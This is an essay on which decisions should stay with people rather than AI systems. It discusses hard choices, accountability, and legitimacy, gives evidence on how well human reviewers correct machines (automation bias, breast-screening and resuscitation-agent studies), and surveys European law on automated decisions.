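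The step from training to behaviour is weaker, because scoring a system with a single number during training doesn't force it to rank every pair of options it meets later. Developers could reward it for answering "on a par" when that is correct. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that anyone could collect the data. If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the choice doesn't show whether they preferred Lisbon or just picked one.

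Wang suggests that a machine could also recognise hard choices by using several scoring functions with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option highest, the machine treats that option as better. Otherwise, it treats the choice as hard. For example, if a laboratory is hiring and could reasonably give experience anywhere from 40% to 60% of the weight and originality the rest, each function would use a different split within that range.

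| Candidate | Score if experience counts for 40% | Score if experience counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A: experience 9, originality 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| B: experience 5, originality 9 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| A with slightly more experience (9.5) | 6.8 | 7.7 |

The two functions rank A and B differently, and they still do after the small improvement to A, just as the diner remained undecided after the cream. A single function with equal weights would have scored A and B equally, then scored A higher after the improvement. Wang has not tested the method, and someone still has to choose the range of weights, but the method shows that a system built from utility functions need not rank every pair of options.

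Chang opposes a general ban on machines making choices for people, but she wants machines to identify hard choices and hand those over. Under Chow's rule, a machine hands over a case because it may be wrong, whereas Chang's proposal could require a machine to hand over the choice between two job candidates even if it were certain of every fact about them. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she argues that ranking options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that machines acting on such rankings at scale would be misaligned with those values.

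Chang thinks a person settles a hard choice by committing to an option. Someone who commits to being an architect creates a new reason to be one, which they couldn't have discovered beforehand by better analysis. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots can't create reasons this way. Wang adds that no known technology lets an AI system revise its own objectives as a person can, and that building such a system could be dangerous because its new objectives might conflict with ours.

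Future machines might overcome this limit, but the argument could still hold in a different form. If a program commits to my being an architect, I don't gain the reason that committing myself would have given me. A parent or a careers adviser can't give me that reason either. So on this argument, such choices belong to the person whose life they will shape, rather than to people in general.

A minority of philosophers hold that hard choices have a best answer that people don't know. If they are right, a more capable machine might find it. Handing every hard choice to a person would also be impractical. Wang points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices and can't wait for an answer. Chang maintains that the fact that options are on a par never makes it permissible to choose by flipping a coin, but a coin seems fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona.

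### Who chooses the standard

Goodman applies his argument to fairness, which people define in incompatible ways. Suppose a court's program labels defendants "high risk" or "low risk". In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those labelled high risk would miss court, as would 20% of those labelled low risk, so the labels mean the same thing in both groups. If half of the first group would miss court, compared with 30% of the second, the program must have labelled 750 people high risk in the first group and 250 in the second. Among people who would attend court, it would have labelled 60% high risk in the first group and about 14% in the second. The program is therefore fair if fairness requires labels to mean the same thing in both groups, but unfair if it requires equal error rates.

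| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 750 | 250 |
| People who would return to court | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled high risk | 300 (60%) | 100 (14%) |

A defendant who would return is over four times as likely to be mislabeled if they are in the first group. Goodman cites a proof by several researchers, including Jon Kleinberg, who also worked on the New York bail study, that these conditions are in general incompatible. A court must choose between labels that mean the same thing for everyone and error rates that are equal across groups, and analyzing the existing facts more accurately won't settle which it should choose.

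It is less clear that the two definitions are on a par. People who argue about fairness usually think their own definition is better, and one side may be right. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adapts Chang's idea to disagreements between groups and concludes that developers should not make such choices for other people. That conclusion is sound whether or not the definitions are on a par, because developers have no special right to impose their own view.

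But choosing a standard is a separate decision from applying it. Wang describes a simulation of American liver transplants in which researchers compared hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel to reach a sicker patient. They eliminated any rule that was worse than another in some respect and better in none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Under this argument, people must choose the rule, but a program can then make thousands of decisions by using it to rank the patients for each liver.

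### Accountability

According to *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, a 1979 IBM training manual argued that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations often separate the two roles. For example, a shop answers to its customers for a clerk's mistakes, even if the clerk has left.

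Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it. Nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that keeps learning, and the machine can't take responsibility itself. Some of the harm it causes will therefore be nobody's responsibility, which Matthias called a "responsibility gap". In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. If a robot kills soldiers who are surrendering, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the robot. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

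The best reply is that the law can hold owners liable without proof of fault. Manufacturers already pay for some defects they could not have prevented, and employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Liability also improves the expected-cost calculation, because a firm that must pay for all the harm its machine does has to include other people's losses in L.

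Liability can still be hard to assign. Bonderud describes an April 2024 crash in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist while the driver was looking at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but one could also blame Tesla, its programmers or the regulator. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warns that when accountability is shared, often no one is held accountable. But large organisations had this problem long before they used AI, and a law or contract can reduce it by stating beforehand who will pay.

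Compensation is a poor substitute for blame when someone has died or spent months in jail. The victims may want a person to explain the decision and admit it was wrong. An executive can explain why the company gave the machine authority, but perhaps not why the machine made a particular choice. This is a reason to have a named person answer for each grant of machine authority, with the power to withdraw it, but not to have a person make every decision, except perhaps a decision to kill someone.

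More capable machines would not remove the need for such a person. They may make fewer mistakes and explain them better, but their actions could also be harder to predict. Liability without fault works in either case, so it is a better safeguard than waiting for machines to become predictable.

### The claim to be judged by a person

A state needs more than accurate predictions to justify jailing people. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm, John Danaher argued that a public procedure is legitimate only if the people it governs can take part in it and understand it. Most of us would want a say even if a wise dictator governed well. Complex algorithms leave less room for participation, and few people can follow their reasoning, so growing reliance on them threatens legitimacy even if it improves the results.

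In 2020, the law professor Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision. He concluded that neither accuracy, participation, the giving of reasons nor human dignity justifies one, because people err too, a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and a machine can also take account of evidence that a defendant submits. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, using the term more broadly than statisticians do to mean that the system meets standards of accuracy, equality and privacy.

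Huq's case is strongest when the machine is clearly better. Suppose judges would needlessly jail 100 of 1,000 defendants and a machine would needlessly jail 60. Insisting on judges would give all 1,000 a hearing before a person, but it would also needlessly jail 40 more people, and it would be hard to convince them that this protected their dignity.

One reply supports a narrower right. A judge lives under the same laws as the defendant, can be moved by what the defendant says, and has to take public responsibility for the sentence or detention. Someone facing jail may reasonably want this from whoever sends them there. A defendant whom the court releases has much less to complain about. A court could therefore let a program release people but require a judge to make any decision to jail someone. The selective-labels problem supports a similar arrangement, but only while the program's estimates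 are unreliable, whereas this argument would still apply if they became reliable.

Keeping the judge does harm if the judge jails people whom the program would have released. A court could reduce that harm by requiring the judge and the program to agree before jailing anyone. This would only partly protect defendants from the errors of either one, and the public would have to accept extra risk, because some of the people released would miss court or hurt someone.

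Danaher's argument is stronger for the system as a whole than for single cases. Citizens rarely take part in individual bail decisions, but they can elect the people who decide how much risk a court should accept. They lose that control if officials no longer understand the machine well enough to change it, or can't run the courts without it. This danger may grow with capability, because a very good machine is harder to give up. Several legal systems already give people some right to human involvement, but having that right in every case would not by itself prevent the wider loss of control.

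### Authority that serves a person's own reasons

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on their own reasons by following its directions than by judging for themselves. He called this the "normal justification thesis". Raz also thought the directions should be based on those reasons. For example, a pharmacist's instructions should depend on the patient's health, not on which drug earns the most.

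An authority's directions are meant to replace a person's own weighing of the reasons. Suppose a program is right about dangerous combinations of medicines 95% of the time, while a patient is right 70% of the time. If the patient follows the program only when they agree with it, they will still be right only 70% of the time. To benefit from the program's accuracy, the patient also has to follow it when they disagree.

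This thesis does not require the authority to be human, so it would allow machines to have authority over drug combinations, and over more subjects as machines improve. Under the thesis, a machine's authority would depend on the person and the subject, so the program may have authority over the patient but not over a pharmacologist who is right 99% of the time.

Stephen Darwall objected that being worth obeying is different from having a right to command. I might do best to follow a financial expert's every instruction, but the expert can't demand that I do. This objection matters most when a state or employer imposes a machine's decisions on people who haven't agreed to them. The machine's accuracy is then one reason to give it authority, but the institution also needs a legitimate way to do so. The objection matters less for a patient who has chosen to use the program and can stop.

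Raz also held that an authority is justified only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. Accuracy can't satisfy this independence condition. Suppose a program chose people's spouses, and 90% of its couples were happy, compared with 60% of couples who chose each other. Many people would still want to choose their own spouse. Under Raz's condition, the program could advise them but would have no authority over them, even if 99% of its couples were happy.

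Raz's condition blocks human authority as firmly as machine authority. A father who chooses his daughter's husband violates it, and so does a doctor who overrules a competent patient. It gives a defendant no reason to prefer a judge to a program, because the defendant doesn't decide in either case. Raz's account therefore supports reserving some choices for the person they most affect, but it is not a general argument for having people decide instead of machines.

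### Speaking for a patient who can't decide

End-of-life care tests these arguments because the person with the best claim to decide may be unconscious. If a patient's heart stops, doctors can attempt resuscitation, which may prolong life but also suffering, and someone else often has to say whether the patient would have wanted it. Relatives get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026). Some patients also have nobody they trust to speak for them, including six of the 15 people in the paper's own study.

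Sim and colleagues, working in Singapore, built an AI agent on the language model GPT-4o and asked 15 participants to train it to represent them. All were over 40, and most had experience of serious illness, their own or a relative's. They told the agent which activities they valued, what they wanted from care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with a family in conflict. In each one, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning. Their feedback became part of the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

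Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they agreed only after reading its reasoning. The recommendation matched the original choice in 56 of 75 cases (75%), which is a better measure of how well the agent could predict someone's wishes.

Even 75% may overstate the agent's ability. A rule of choosing resuscitation for everyone in the two scenarios with the better outlook, and for nobody in the other three, would have matched 53 of the participants' 75 choices, three fewer than the agent. Comparing the agent's 75% with relatives' success rate of about two-thirds is also unreliable, because the agent had just received a detailed account of each person's preferences, and the relatives were in different studies. The model is old, so a newer one might do better.

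The nine changes of mind are harder to interpret. One participant said the agent had given her words for what she was feeling, so it may have helped some people discover what they wanted, but it may also have talked others out of it. Relatives can do the same, but a widely used agent could push thousands of patients in the same direction. Another participant said his trust would depend on who owned the agent and what conflicts of interest they had.

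Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one stated preference between scenarios. For some of them, prolonging life and avoiding suffering may have been on a par, leaving no settled wish to predict. A better model can recover a wish that a patient expressed unclearly, but not one the patient never formed. A machine could faithfully report a patient's commitment to refusing resuscitation. Without such a commitment, a machine or relative answering for the patient is making a new choice.

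Some participants still preferred a machine to the available people. One said she would trust the agent more than relatives who wanted her to live at any cost, or doctors who felt bound to resuscitate her. Another had panicked in his mother's last hours and told the doctor the opposite of what she wanted. But others wanted a doctor or a relative to approve the agent's recommendation, and one wanted a human witness when she recorded her wishes, because dealing with the agent alone felt cold.

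Raz's independence condition allows a patient to appoint a machine as their agent, because choosing who will speak for you is itself an exercise of independence. A patient who would prefer a machine to an estranged brother has a reason we should respect. The condition does rule out a hospital appointing the machine without asking the patient. The appointment is therefore the decision that should stay with the patient, who should make it while still able to. Under the accountability argument, a doctor or other named person should also be able to stop the agent if its instructions are out of date or plainly don't fit the case.

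The study's evidence is too weak to justify letting an agent like this decide alone today. The agent could reasonably help people record their wishes and help doctors find what a patient has said. If later agents predicted recorded wishes much better than relatives did, refusing to let patients appoint such an agent would be hard to defend.

### What greater capability would change

The arguments for leaving some decisions to people weaken as machines improve, to the extent that they rely on machines making worse choices. Dreyfus's argument is already much weaker, and Smith's would weaken somewhat if machines got better at handling unfamiliar cases. The others would still partly hold, but most of them justify reserving fewer decisions for people than their supporters claim.

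| Argument | Effect of more capable machines | What should stay with people |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Weakens, except where a relationship matters | Roles in which people want another person's understanding |
| Hard choices | Machines may recognise them, but can't commit for someone else | Choices about one's own life, and the standards a system applies |
| Accountability | Little effect | Answering for a grant of authority, and withdrawing it |
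| Legitimacy | Weakens for accuracy, but may strengthen for public control | Control of public rules, and perhaps the decision to jail someone |
| Raz's account | Supports more machine authority | Choices where deciding for oneself matters more than the result |

If a machine had a better record than the head of a laboratory at choosing research directions, the head would have few grounds for keeping every such choice. A funder could reasonably ask the laboratory to follow the machine, since the money is meant to produce results. But researchers who spend years on a question are also deciding how to spend part of their lives, and a better forecast would not give the machine authority to make them keep working on it.

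## Whether human review corrects the machine

Many organisations have a machine analyse each case and recommend a decision, which a person then approves or rejects. This review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce by rejecting correct recommendations. Human review appeals to people who disagree about reserved decisions because it seems to add a person's judgement and accountability to the machine's accuracy.

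### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the machine. If an automated refund agent misreads a price, a clerk can catch the error by checking the order record, but not from the agent's summary alone. The reviewer must also have the competence and time to make the decision alone. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, notes that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

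Reviewers also need to be free to overrule the program in practice. Most are formally allowed to, but they may risk more blame for overruling it than for following it. If a judge releases someone whom a program rated high risk and that person hurts somebody, the judge will have to explain why they ignored the warning, whereas a judge who follows the program can point to the score. Even a competent judge with plenty of time may therefore agree with the program more often than they should.

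### When review improves accuracy

Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

This is lower than e only if ed > (1 − e)f, which means that

e > f/(d + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of the machine's errors and overturns 5% of its correct outputs. Review then improves accuracy only if the machine's error rate is above 0.05/0.35, or about 14%.

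| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24.5% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 3% | 7% |
| 1% | 5.7% |

The refund machine in the earlier example gets 3% of requests wrong. Out of 10,000 requests, this reviewer would correct 90 of its 300 errors and add 485 new ones. To reduce the total while still catching 30% of the errors, they would have to overturn fewer than one in 108 correct decisions. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and overturns 1% of correct decisions would improve the results of any machine with an error rate above 1.1%. This break-even error rate depends only on the reviewer, so a reviewer who improved the results of last year's model may worsen those of a more accurate model this year.

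Review that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if it prevents the more serious kind of error. The eye-screening machine cleared 8,575 patients, 25 of whom needed a specialist. If the first reviewer checked only these patients, they would find seven or eight of the 25 and refer about 430 others needlessly. At the earlier prices of £20,000 for a missed case and £300 for a needless referral, this would prevent £150,000 of harm and cause about £128,000. Paying the reviewer £10 per patient would turn that gain into a loss of £64,000. But if the reviewer overturned only 2% of the correct decisions, the clinic would gain about £13,000 after paying the reviewer.

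### Automation bias and lost skills

Automation bias lowers d, the share of errors a reviewer catches. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false alert telling them to shut down an engine did so, though they said in interviews that they wouldn't. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Adding a second person may not help much, since a study of pilots found as much automation bias with another crew member present as without one.

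It is often sensible to rely on a machine that is usually right. If it makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day will see about one mistake a week. A reviewer who checked every case thoroughly would spend nearly all of that effort on correct decisions, and few people can keep this up.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people get worse at correcting machines as the machines improve. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers had automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, but they left operators with the tasks they could not automate, including handling emergencies. An operator who had only watched for months would be out of practice when an emergency required unusual skill.

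Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor machines reliably. Research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" when the computer makes them because human judgement isn't good enough, since the person checking has no good basis for rejecting them.

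The first operators of an automated plant had learned the work by hand, so they could still supervise it well. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. The same could be true of clerks who have never decided a refund themselves, or junior programmers who have only approved a machine's code. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of published cases, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

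Some evidence suggests that doctors who use AI get worse at working without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall. Still, a drop this large would matter a great deal if these doctors had to notice when the AI was wrong.

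### What experiments on combined decisions found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the widest test of whether people and machines decide better together. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

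The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Performance of the combination | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Compared with the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| Compared with the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

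A company that compares its staff with and without AI will therefore usually see an improvement. But where the AI was better than the people, letting it decide alone would on average have been better still. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations of people and AI, because luck is more likely to have raised the better of two measured scores. This probably doesn't explain a difference as large as the one between +0.46 and −0.54.

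In one set of experiments, people and an AI working together were more accurate than the AI alone at one task but less accurate at another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, and a reviewer who always knew which one to believe could have reached those scores. People came close with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better by always following the AI.

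Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits their results, but they did not test it directly. They also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging because designers often rely on both to make review work. The results varied greatly between experiments, the participants ranged from doctors to people recruited online, and the AI systems were older than today's. If machines overtake people at more kinds of decisions, human review will more often resemble the hotel task than the bird task.

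A randomised trial with doctors had a similar result. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose, and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, so the doctors might have done better with training in how to use it. The trial also used only six cases, and none involved examining a patient.

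### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat a chatbot that is often wrong. They gave 1,372 people short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They were also nearly 12 percentage points more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

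Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. In a third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. Together, the payment and feedback doubled the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants overrode. The last column below applies the reviewer formula to these rates.

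| Experiment | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.2% | 7.3% | 27% |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% |

These break-even rates are somewhat low, because the formula assumes that anyone who overrides a wrong answer replaces it with the right one. Even with payment and feedback, people's overrides would have helped only if the chatbot had been wrong at least 16% of the time.

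The puzzles were a hard test because the chatbot made the same mistakes people tend to make. A clerk would spot a refund of ten times the price much more easily. The participants were also solving puzzles for small rewards, not reviewing cases in their own profession. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers controlled its answers, though a newer model might explain a wrong answer more persuasively.

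### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that people and software can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southern Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every scan there, but in the trial, software was used to choose whether a scan needed one reader or two.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could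 read a scan alone.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers screening found in each group and how much reading it took. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

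| | With software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening in the software group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

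Finding 76 more cancers prevented at most a few dozen interval cancers, and perhaps none. Later screening would probably have found many of the others, but some might never have caused harm, since 23 of the extra cancers had not spread beyond where they started and such cancers don't always become dangerous. Patients therefore probably benefit less than one might expect from the 29% figure, though the saving in radiologists' time is clear.

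The approach probably succeeded in part because the software directed the radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to contain cancer. In earlier studies, the highest-scoring tenth of scans contained nearly 90% of the cancers that screening found. If the share was 90% in the trial, about one in 17 of the scans read by two radiologists contained a cancer that screening found, compared with one in 1,400 of the rest. The radiologists also met the conditions for good review, because they had the image itself and most had years of practice reading scans without software.

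The trial shows that the software improved the radiologists' work. It can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's decisions, because it had no third group in which the software decided alone. Reading scans when only one in 1,400 contains a cancer is close to the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do. It would be useful to know how many cancers the single readers found in scans the software scored low, and how many they dismissed after the software had marked them. One unit did all the reading, so a hospital with less experienced radiologists might not get the same results.

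### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ineffective review can do harm beyond the individual decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. For example, if critics complain that a program for detecting welfare fraud is inaccurate, the agency can reply that an official makes every final decision, even if that official approves hundreds of accusations a day.

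Green would instead make an agency justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public then approved the plan through a democratic process. MASAI shows that people can work well with algorithms, and it fits Green's proposal because the researchers tested the arrangement before recommending it.

Even weak review may be better than none if the agency would run the same program anyway, because without reviewers nobody would notice an absurd result. This is a reasonable argument for keeping review while the agency collects evidence, but a poor one for making it permanent without testing it. Reviewers may add more errors than they remove, and keeping them on untested gives the agency no reason to improve the program.

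*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human reviewer with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. Elish's cases include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

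In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had given one person a long, uneventful monitoring task of the kind people are known to do badly, and had switched off the car's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

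Elish's argument affects who should answer for a machine's decisions. If a company makes its reviewer accountable but allows a minute for each file, it has found someone to blame without giving them control. The manager who sets the reviewer's workload and can withdraw the machine's authority has much more influence over how many errors get through. Reviewers should still answer for errors they miss through carelessness, but only if they had a fair chance of catching them.

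### Making review work better

A firm can measure its reviewers by planting errors among the machine's outputs. If it inserts 200 false recommendations over several months and a reviewer catches 60, the catch rate is 30%, give or take about six percentage points. The firm also needs to measure how often the reviewer overturns recommendations known to be right, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The software must stop any planted error that the reviewer approves from taking effect.

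Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. Airports test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags, then telling the screeners afterwards that the images were fake. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. They might then do all the work themselves and have to check the computer as well. Telling reviewers immediately which errors were planted should reduce this problem, though a large number of planted errors may still make them too suspicious. Planted errors must also resemble the machine's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

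Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's, much as the MASAI radiologists read the scans before seeing the marks. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that making people think before they saw an AI system's advice reduced overreliance, though the most effective designs were also the least popular. But participants in the Singapore study of resuscitation choices also decided first, and they still switched to the agent's view in nearly half of the cases where it differed from theirs.

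Deciding first also takes as long as deciding without a machine, so it removes most of the savings. A shop could have its clerks decide first on a random sample of refunds, to measure the machine's performance and keep the clerks in practice. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Airlines also encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

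These measurements may show that a review does more harm than good. A shop whose clerks introduce more errors into refund decisions than they correct should stop routine review and have them handle the requests the machine refers to them. A court can't measure its reviewers as completely, because of the selective-labels problem. To assess a judge's decisions to jail people the program would have released, it would need a comparison of strict and lenient judges like the one in New York.

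## Where law and institutions have drawn the line

Lawmakers have had to decide where people must stay involved, usually without measuring whether human reviewers help. They can require a person where machines are not capable enough, in which case the rule should change as machines improve. They can require one wherever a mistake would do serious harm. Or they can rely on a principle, such as the view that only a person should take away someone's liberty, which applies however accurate the machine is. Actual rules often mix these reasons, which makes it hard to predict how they will change.

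### Decisions about individuals

As early as 1978, French law barred courts on principle from relying on an automatic profile of someone's personality, however accurate, in any ruling that involved judging that person's behaviour.

The main European rule today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing a loan counts, but refusing a £40 refund almost certainly doesn't. A firm may still automate a significant decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

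Article 22 therefore applies according to what is at stake in a decision, however accurate the program is. A lender whose program makes half as many mistakes as its staff has the same duty to provide a reviewer as one whose program makes twice as many. A related EU directive, which covers police and criminal courts, bars solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law permits them with safeguards. A program that could only release defendants would probably be easier to justify under this rule than one that could also jail them.

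Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having a clerk approve every result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant would have had nobody to question, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision.

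The court's test of whether a lender relies strongly on a score is close to asking whether outcomes would differ if no person were involved. It is a better test than checking whether a person signed the decision, but the court didn't specify how strong the reliance must be. The ruling clearly covers a bank that refuses nearly every applicant below a cut-off score, but it may not cover one that refuses 60% of them after reading their files.

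Lawmakers have since moved to loosen these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could call automation "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, went further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also treats a decision as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, so approving files unread shouldn't count.

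Under the British approach, most of the protection comes after the decision and depends on people asking for it. If a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of them complain, even a perfect reviewer will correct only 50 mistakes. This takes far less staff time than reviewing every case, but people who don't know how to complain get little benefit.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. They don't have to approve each decision, but two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but should not replace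 them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

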